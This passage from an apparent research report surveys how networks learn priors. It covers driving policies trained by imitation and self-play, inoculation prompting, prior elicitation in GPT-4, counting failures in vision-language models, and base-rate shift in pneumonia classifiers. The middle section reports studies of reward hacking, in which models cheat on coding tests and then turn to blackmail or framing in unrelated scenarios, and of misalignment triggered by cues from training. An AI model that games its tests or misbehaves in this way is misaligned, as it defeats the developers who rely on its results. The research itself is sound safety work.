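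The dashboard light is an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave some networks the previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the networks with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when they played.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving video game, a network that could see the car's recent path matched new recordings more closely than one that couldn't, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though the counts varied so much that this difference is weak evidence by itself. These results are what one would expect if the network was repeating its last action, but they don't prove it, because the recent path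 also contains useful information about the car's motion.

The first remedies were methods for finding which inputs the expert was responding to. With n separate inputs, there are 2^n subsets the expert could be using. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs, then let it act with different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward or best matched the expert's advice. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed only repetition of the last action, which allowed a simpler method that uses recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the state in which a task begins to find inputs that the network should ignore. They tested this on two small control problems, so it is unclear how well it would work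 on camera images of traffic.

More recent driving research relies less on selecting the right inputs and more on training while the network is in control. When the network fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels the next moment "brake". Repeating the last action is then wrong in the training data too, so the network has to find a better cue. A reward for avoiding collisions has a similar effect. Neither method guarantees that the network will use the pedestrian as its cue, but both penalise it for failing to start braking.

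### A driver trained without human examples

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without any human recordings. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a map, and a single network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination. It receives reward for arriving and for keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs.

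The researchers varied how much each of these mattered to each road user. As a result, some drove cautiously, some were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network received the settings of the road user it was controlling, but not those of the others. It also received other vehicles' positions and speeds, but it had no memory, so it could not work out over time what kind of driver it was facing. Its expectations about unfamiliar road users should therefore depend heavily on the mix of driving styles the researchers chose.

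One full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a United States average of one police-reported crash about every 829,000 km. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1,900 such crashes over the same distance.

Even in this simulator, most driving was uneventful, and the researchers discarded up to 80% of the samples because the chosen action had turned out about as well as the network predicted. Some skills still took a long time to appear. For example, when an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, the cars got through reliably only after about 90 million km of training.

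The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had trained on none of them and its competitors were specialists. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers, assessing their own system, examined each collision and judged that only five in Waymax and none in nuPlan were both avoidable and the policy's fault. The scenarios in both benchmarks come from real recordings, but a formula controls how the other vehicles speed up and brake. The tests therefore show less about how the policy would deal with people than the researchers imply when they describe them as driving among human drivers.

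In a separate simulation, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. This figure isn't directly comparable to the human crash rate, because every other road user was a copy of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety.

### Expectations about imaginary people

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined a second network, used in training to estimate the future reward from a given situation. It gave low values to positions in front of a moving vehicle and to taking a sharp corner too fast. As the car's speed rose, the region of low value moved from in front of the other vehicle to behind it. These values are better evidence of a learned expectation than a record of when the car braked would be, because the network estimates future reward directly. But each estimate combines the probability of a collision with the size of the penalty for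 it, so it does not give a separate p(h | c).

The policy could not have learned that children are common near schools. Its inputs describe lanes, road edges, stop lines, traffic lights and nearby road users, none of which distinguish a school from an office. Destinations were also random, so only the road layout could make pedestrians more common in some places than others. The policy may have learned a lot from the simulator about how a conflict develops once a pedestrian is in view, but much less about where to expect pedestrians.

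The simulated pedestrians were unusual too. The same network controlled them and the cars, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that they moved according to the same equations as the vehicles. In the CARLA benchmark, 20% of the policy's infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car's attempt to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider this a fault of the benchmark, but a real child chasing a ball might not react either, and a policy trained among pedestrians who try to avoid collisions may not expect that. *SHRED* addresses part of the problem by giving vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards, destinations and ways of moving.

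Later research suggests that self-play policies come to rely on the behaviour of their copies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies at different stages of training, up to 100 billion steps. With a simple reward, the policies almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves, but they were less reliable in rule-based traffic, and further training did not eliminate the difference. The paper credits Gigaflow's random mix of driving styles with overcoming this weakness. If that is right, the variety of other drivers matters more than the number of kilometres driven, much as the variety of tasks did in the regression experiments.

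*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller attempt to repeat the Gigaflow result on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in specially built scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also collected the reward at traffic-light stop lines in ways the researchers had not intended.

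It is also uncertain whether a system needs to train against copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that drove one vehicle among recorded and rule-based traffic during training with versions that also drove up to ten of the other vehicles. Average performance was comparable, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Self-play may therefore be most useful when a developer has no good recordings or traffic model to train against.

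### Combining human examples with reward

A policy that knows only its copies may also puzzle the people around it. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies which maximise reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. One solution is to reward the policy for behaving as people do. A common way to write this is

average reward − λ × (divergence of the policy from human behaviour)

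where λ sets how strongly human behaviour holds the policy back, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier derivation. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

(how often humans choose a) × exp(reward for a / λ)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with human behaviour in place of the prior. Suppose people at a certain junction pull out 10% of the time and wait 90% of the time, and pulling out earns 2 points more. The policy pulls out 15% of the time with λ = 4 and 45% of the time with λ = 1, and the share approaches 100% as λ approaches zero. Human examples therefore influence the policy most where the reward differs little between actions. However, the term that replaces the prior describes how likely people are to take each action, not how likely different things are to be on the road.

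*SPACeR* describes an earlier method that uses a small amount of human driving in this way, and replaces it with a large imitation model that scores how human-like each action is. It reports results competitive with the best imitation policies. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that the earlier kind of penalty ties the policy to the recorded behaviour and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. Both points seem fair, since recordings are a good guide to how people behave at an ordinary junction, but few contain emergencies, so they are a poor guide to those.

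Another combination uses reward to produce the expert and imitation to copy it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trained a teacher by self-play, with exact information about its surroundings. A student that saw only images then drove among copies of itself, and the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student reached. This is DAgger with an expert that can label dangerous situations without risk. The student passed a driving score of 60 in roughly 1/3,000 as many steps as a policy that learned from the same images by reward alone. The comparison does not seem to count the teacher's training, which took 25 billion steps, but one teacher can train many students. The student inherits whatever false expectations the teacher learned from driving among copies of itself.

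### Do lessons spread beyond the training situation?

Unlike a driving policy, a language model performs many kinds of task, so training it on one may change its behaviour on others. Developers often reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests. Some models learn to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model might learn only that cheating earns reward in this exercise, or it might start to behave badly in other tasks.

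Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves outside that task, whether the model learns by imitation or by reward. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then found the same kind of spread in models that learned to cheat under reinforcement learning.

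Two groups proposed a remedy in 2025 called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, and removes the instruction when the model goes into use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model went on to use both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

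Log loss suggests why this might work. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 99% when told to speak Spanish. The loss on a Spanish training answer is then 4.61 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. With the instruction, training has little to correct about the Spanish, but the model still doesn't expect the capitals, so it learns them. Tan and colleagues propose essentially this mechanism. In this report's terms, the instruction supplies a context, so the model can fit the data without changing its expectations in every other context.

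Their further tests support this account. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, including insecure code. For insecure code, a prompt telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. After the researchers taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against speaking Spanish. A matching test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, showed a weaker effect.

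Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a misleading prior in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this relationship. A model trained normally relied on the false cue and did badly. A model whose training prompts told it to give reviews about ambience a higher score avoided most of this loss in accuracy, at least with the best wording.

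Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations. In four of the five cases they checked, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could also matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

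### Inoculation under reward

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, so their results do not show what happens under reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model learned to cheat on nearly all of them. Jose and Stastny then evaluated it in unrelated scenarios where it could, for example, blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these scenarios than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in training, models still learned to cheat but scored about as well in the unrelated scenarios as models that never had.

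MacDiarmid and colleagues reported the same benefit at Anthropic. However, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit in a replication with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The prompt that asked the model to cheat even produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour. According to a reply to a reader in the discussion below the post, low rates and wide error bars make this part of the results hard to interpret. The two positive results are therefore more informative, but they don't establish which models and tasks the method works for.

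Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether one could change a model's beliefs before training instead of adding a prompt during it. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. Its answers then reflected this view, and continued to do so in debates. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated beliefs are thus a poor guide to how it will generalise from later training.

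### A context with the wrong boundaries

Even when inoculation works, the unwanted behaviour may still appear under other conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Conditional misalignment* by making test questions resemble the training data. In one experiment without inoculation, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish were poisonous, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions, but when the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave harmful answers up to 8.7% of the time, including to questions unrelated to food.

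Inoculated models had similar weaknesses. In one case, GPT-4.1 was trained on data that taught it to answer as Hitler, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a prompt of this kind, most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the inoculation prompt they nearly always did, and some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Training had tied the behaviour to a context, but the models responded partly to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. The drivers who treat a wide, smooth road as a motorway despite its lower speed limit make a similar mistake.

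Reinforcement learning may produce less context-dependent misbehavior than imitation, because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, and compared this with fine-tuning it on another model's wrong answers. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 misbehaved only under the exact inoculation prompt, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

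*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that produce the unwanted behaviour during training. The developer removes these weights afterwards. This greatly weakened the unexpected triggers, although it is uncertain how much better the method is overall than others. With any of these methods, a developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could easily miss a behaviour that depends on a cue from training.

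## What priors do language and vision models hold, and do they yield to evidence?

Researchers can calculate the prior that a network trained on coins should have because they know its mix of training tasks. Nobody knows that mix for a large language model, so researchers have to measure its priors, and asking the model is unreliable. Jose and Stastny's model kept stating beliefs that were a poor guide to its behaviour. Stated confidence can also be misleading. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had two models answer questions about altered pictures and then rate their confidence. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but only 18% of their answers were right.

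### Drawing out a prior with a chain of questions

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses a method from psychology in which each answer supplies the evidence for the next question. To find out how long GPT-4 expects men to live, Zhu and Griffiths told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 predicted again for a man of that age.

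A chain might run like this, with invented numbers. The starting lifespan is a deliberately absurd 150, and the program picks an age of 96. GPT-4 predicts a lifespan of 101. The program then picks 40 from the range 1 to 101, and GPT-4 predicts 79. Next it picks 23, and GPT-4 predicts 82. An age of 40 contains almost no information about the original 150, so the later predictions mostly reflect what GPT-4 already expected.

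The method assumes that the model combines prior and evidence by Bayes' rule, and that it draws its answer at random from the posterior instead of always giving the likeliest one. It also assumes that the program produces evidence in the way the model supposes. Imagine many chains whose lifespans h currently follow the prior, p(h). The program draws an age d for each, and the model replaces each h with a new draw from p(h | d). Since

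p(d) × p(h | d) = p(h) × p(d | h)

the new pairs of age and lifespan have the same distribution as the old ones, and the new lifespans again follow p(h). Chains that start elsewhere drift towards this distribution. Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling.

The coins from earlier show how quickly this can happen. Coin A lands heads 20% of the time and coin B 80%. Suppose a model's prior for coin B is 10%. In each round the model sees one toss and names a coin, which the program then tosses for the next round. If every chain starts with coin B, the share of chains in which the model names B falls to 25% after one round, 13% after two and about 10% after three.

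A model that always names the likelier coin would name A after either a head or a tail, so its prior for B would misleadingly appear to be zero in the chains. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the difference between random and deterministic answering and proposes a way to identify which one a model follows. Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4 to sample from its own output probabilities, which makes the assumption of random answering more plausible but does not guarantee it.

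### What GPT-4 expected

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each quantity and compared the final answers with people's answers in earlier experiments. For six everyday quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and baking times for cakes, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. If the method works as intended, GPT-4 has a different prior for each kind of quantity, which is a coarse form of p(h | c). But the researchers had the human results only as published graphs, so they judged the match by eye.

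The coin experiment is harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and estimated how many of another hundred would land heads. That estimate then set the chance of heads for the next round's ten tosses. Over the rounds its estimates moved towards 0% and 100%, as people's do, which Zhu and Griffiths read as a prior that favours extreme rates. However, a model that just repeated the share of heads it had seen would also reach 0% or 100%, because eventually all ten tosses would land the same way and every later toss would match them. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4 expects of coins.

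A better test of a measured prior is whether it predicts answers to questions that weren't used to measure it. Zhu and Griffiths had GPT-4 estimate how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, given how many DNA fragments were active with and without it. They used the chains to measure GPT-4's prior for these strengths, then varied the number of fragments and compared its new estimates with Bayesian predictions. For proteins that switch genes on, the typical error was 0.19 with the measured prior and 0.21 with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the error was 0.27 with the measured prior and 0.26 with the uniform one, although predictions from the measured prior correlated better with GPT-4's estimates. Overall, the measured prior predicted the estimates only slightly better than the uniform prior did.

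They also applied the method to events that GPT-4 often declines to forecast directly. The model's median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates depend on an arbitrary rule for generating the evidence, so the assumption that GPT-4 uses the same rule is especially doubtful here.

One can also check whether a model uses the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to do this by collecting the model's predictions for many inputs, then calculating which settings of a simple formula would best reproduce them. The result is informative only if the model behaves roughly as though it used a formula of that kind.

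### Similarity that depends on context

Many vision networks turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and give similar images similar lists. An image gets the same list whatever other images appear with it. People judge similarity more flexibly. Someone asked to pick the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart might choose the dog, because the other two are vehicles. If a picture of a deer is added, they might choose the canoe instead, because all the other pictures include an animal.

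Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added this kind of flexibility without changing the networks that produce the embeddings. They calculated the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xiᵀ A(c) xj

where each x is an image's embedding after a learned adjustment that ignores context. A(c) is a grid of weights that a small added network calculates from the context image. With a deer as context, the weights can emphasise whatever distinguishes animals. The model picks the two most similar images and calls the third the odd one out.

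The researchers trained this on about a million examples derived from human choices and tested it with six vision networks. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Versions that ignored the context image matched them in 46% to 60% of cases, and versions that used it matched them in 54% to 69%. Using the context image improved each network's agreement with people by 7 to 10 percentage points.

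The way the examples were made complicates this result. The original participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues combined those two with an image the participant had rejected, and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. A model could therefore succeed by finding the image least like the context, without comparing the three images with one another. The researchers compared their method with models that ignored the context, but not with that rule. They acknowledge that participants never judged whether the two chosen images resembled each other, and that only one person judged each display.

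The experiment shows that fixed embeddings contain enough information for context-sensitive comparisons, and that a small network can learn to make these comparisons from human examples. It does not show that vision networks acquire this ability on their own. Similarities are also not probabilities, so even a perfect score would not show what probability the network assigns to a canoe being near a deer.

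### Learning what a user wants

An expectation is only useful if evidence can change it. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of an assistant that makes personal recommendations and should gradually infer a user's preferences from their choices over several rounds. Without specific training, language models often use a simple heuristic instead, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

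Suppose an assistant starts with an 80% probability that a traveller wants the cheapest flight and a 20% probability that she wants the fastest. She then chooses a faster, more expensive flight. Travellers who want the fastest flight make that choice 90% of the time, and those who want the cheapest make it 10% of the time. The assistant should raise its probability that she wants the fastest flight to 69%, and to 95% if she makes the same kind of choice again. An assistant that relies on the fixed heuristic that travellers want the cheapest flight will still recommend it in the tenth round.

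Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to correct this by training language models to copy the predictions of a Bayesian reasoner. Before this training, the models fell far short of the Bayesian standard, consistent with the failures Falck and colleagues found in formal checks. Qiu and colleagues report that the training greatly improved the models, and they conclude that language models can learn reasoning skills from examples and generalise them to new domains.

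A model can learn how much to conclude from the evidence so far by copying an ideal reasoner's predictions, even though some of them are wrong. After one choice, even an ideal reasoner often cannot know what the user wants. Training on the user's actual preferences instead would teach the model answers that may depend on facts the evidence does not reveal.

The generalisation matters most for the question of priors, because a look-up table would not carry over to a new domain. A stricter transfer test would keep the domain and make the evidence less reliable, for example by telling the model that a colleague sometimes books the traveller's flights.

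### When the familiar answer wins

In recommendations, the model starts with little evidence and gains more each round. Pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts are a harsher test, because all the evidence is visible at once and contradicts what the model has learned. Vo and colleagues tested five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used image editors and programs to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth leg, add a stripe to the Adidas logo, and change flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures overall and 2% on the altered animals.

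*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, with 554 pairs of pictures and 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other differs only in the number of one feature, such as a rabbit's ears, of which there might be four. Models chose their answer from four numbers.

| Who answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures | Usual number given for altered pictures |
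|---|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2025, all seven kinds of picture | 100% | 17% | 76% |
| The same models, animals only | 100% | 2% | 94% |
| People who saw the animals for two seconds | 100% | 94% | 5% |
| 16 models in the 2026 test | 92% | 50% | 39% |
| People in the 2026 test, by majority vote | 99% | 98% | Not given |

The higher score on the 2026 test doesn't measure progress, because some of its alterations are much more obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads, and guessing among four numbers gives 25%. A better sign of progress is GPT-5's score of 31% on Vo and colleagues' pictures. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time, but animals' legs only 5% of the time.

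The human score in the last row also slightly overstates individual accuracy, because it counts the majority answer of 25 viewers. If each viewer were independently right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But the viewers in Vo and colleagues' study answered individually and still did far better than the models.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures in the *CounterCount* test, 97%, but scored 48% on altered ones. Two open models scored lower on normal pictures but reached 65% and 62% on altered ones. A test with only normal pictures therefore cannot show whether a model counts or recalls the usual number. The best current systems may do better, because the 16 models tested did not include the most capable ones of 2026, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the main test.

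Size alone does not seem to determine whether a model yields to evidence. In *CounterCount*, larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, except in one family. But in both families of open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger model gave the usual answer more often.

Models also seem to pick up priors from the image itself and apply them too strongly. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, models gave the number that fit the pattern 43% of the time and the correct number 22% of the time. They could not have memorised these grids from the internet.

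### Too strong a prior, or too little evidence?

When a model says that a five-legged dog in an image has four legs, its prior may be too strong, but it may also have failed to detect the fifth leg or interpreted the question as being about dogs in general.

Strong priors and poor perception are difficult to tell apart because, under Bayes' rule, a model should rely more on its prior when its perception is less reliable. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a dog with five legs, and a model detects the extra leg in 99% of such pictures but also mistakenly detects one in 1% of normal pictures. When it detects a fifth leg, the probability that the dog has five legs is still only about 1%, so a model with an accurate prior should answer "four". Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would scatter the errors over different numbers, whereas 77% of the errors matched the usual number.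 But an ideal observer with poor eyesight would also fall back on the usual number.

A better test is to warn the model that some pictures are altered. By the same calculation, if the model learns that half of them are, detecting a fifth leg should raise the probability of five legs to 99%. So a warning should help a great deal if a reasonable prior is the only obstacle. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 54%. Either the models did not perceive the images well enough, or the warning barely changed what they expected. In the second case, answering "four" is more like a habit triggered by recognising a dog than a prior.

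Both groups tried other changes to the pictures, the questions or the models:

| Change to the test | Models | Change in accuracy on altered pictures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Five, 2025 | +21.1 |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16, 2026 | +4.3 |
| Write the subject's name in the picture | Five, 2025 | −4.5 |
| Replace the subject's name in the question with a general word | 16, 2026 | Almost none |
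| Tell the model to rely only on what is visible | Five, 2025 | +1.9 |
| Ask the model to double-check | Five, 2025 | +2.7 |
| Switch on extended reasoning | Four, 2026 | +3.8 |
| Increase the model's internal attention to the parts to count | 14, 2026 | +3.3 |

Making the subject harder to recognise helped, which supports the view that recognition triggers the usual answer. Removing the background cut the share of usual answers by 41 points, but only about half of the answers that changed became correct, and the rest became other mistakes. So the models often could not count the parts even when they did not give the usual answer.

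A test with o4-mini suggests the same conclusion. Vo and colleagues showed it one normal and one five-legged animal with the correct leg counts, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. In nearly 80% of cases, the model gave a number that was neither usual nor correct. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy under the same conditions, but it may not have been counting, since a model that always answered "five" would have scored 75%.

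To test perception more directly, Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of a small open model. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy from the output of the vision component and 89% accuracy from the last layer of the language component. Yet the model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. This suggests that the information was available almost to the end of the model's processing but the model did not use it.

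The probe may overstate what the model perceived. An editor had added the fifth leg to each five-legged picture, so the probe could have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The same model was right only 66% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model was evidently bad at counting as well as biased. The gain from increasing attention in the *CounterCount* test supports the idea that other models also fail to use some evidence, but the gain is small, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model.

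Misreading the question probably explains little of the models' failure. The five models' accuracy was 16% with wordings like "How many legs does this animal have?", which could be about the species, and 18% with wordings like "Count the legs of this animal", which could hardly be. Telling them to use only what was visible raised accuracy by two percentage points. The grids and chessboards leave less room for this misunderstanding, and models failed on many of those too.

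People also fall back on the usual answer when they get only a brief look. Viewers who saw Vo and colleagues' altered animals for 0.2 seconds counted correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time and almost never gave the usual number. A prior should lose influence like this as evidence improves. Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised the models' accuracy only from 15% to 18%, although enlarging a picture may add less information than a longer look.

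Making a model locate each part before counting helped most. Moondream, which has only two billion parameters, did this for every animal and got 74% right. For Molmo-72B, a larger model, marking the parts first was optional. It got 49% of the animals right overall and 90% of those where it marked the legs, but those may have been the easier pictures.

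## Under what conditions do learned priors fail?

A vision-language model that says a dog has four legs without counting them will be right about almost every dog it sees. Its prior fails in tests because the researchers chose pictures much stranger than those in its training data. Learned priors also fail in more ordinary ways. Developers can correct some of these failures with simple arithmetic, but others go unnoticed until someone tries the system in a new place.

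### The base rate changes

Suppose a developer trains a network on chest X-rays, 30% of which show pneumonia, and a clinic then uses it on patients of whom only 1% have pneumonia. In Bayes' rule, the image affects only the likelihood ratio. One can therefore divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If the network gives an image a 60% probability of pneumonia, its odds are 1.5. The prior odds were 0.429 (30/70) in training but are 0.0101 (1/99) at the clinic. The corrected odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.0101 / 0.429, or about 0.035, a probability of about 3.4%. Without the correction, the clinic would treat such patients as more likely than not to have pneumonia. People who watched dashcam clips with feedback adjusted their criterion when hazards became rare, but a network with fixed weights keeps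 using the old base rate until someone changes it.

The correction assumes that the clinic's pneumonia patients produce the same kinds of images, in the same proportions, as the pneumonia patients in the training data, and that the same holds for healthy patients. If the clinic's cases are milder, so that a certain shadow is only half as common among them, the correct probability of pneumonia for an image with that shadow is about 1.7%. The correction also requires that the network's original probabilities were accurate and that someone knows the new base rate.

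Pneumonia rates can differ widely between hospitals' X-ray collections. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained networks on images from one hospital and plotted their predictions against actual cases at another. The ideal slope is 1, but it was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

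The correction would have fixed only part of this. It multiplies every image's odds by the same factor, so it never changes which of two images scores higher. A common measure of that ordering is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A change of base rate alone doesn't change the AUC, but the Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH, and the NIH network's fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

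So the images or their labels must also have differed within each class, and Zech and colleagues mention two likely reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. X-rays there were also labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which changes what the network is predicting.

### The context comes from a shortcut

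A developer could avoid correcting by hand if the network inferred which hospital an image came from and used that hospital's base rate. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images apparently did this. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, about the same as for the networks trained at a single hospital. Mount Sinai had supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and only 20% of the other images, so scoring each patient by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

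Within those two hospitals, a context-sensitive prior should do this. A doctor who knew the two base rates would use them too. But the network learned to recognise the context by a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not the reason that answer is right. An image from a third hospital either has no familiar cue or has one that suggests the wrong base rate.

To test this, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

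| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new images from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks performed at the hospitals they were trained on, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. They may have performed worse there, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error for its five scores overlap.

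A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

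Training at a single hospital does not remove the danger either. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital but fail on the patients who need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It would then do well in tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who don't yet have a tube.

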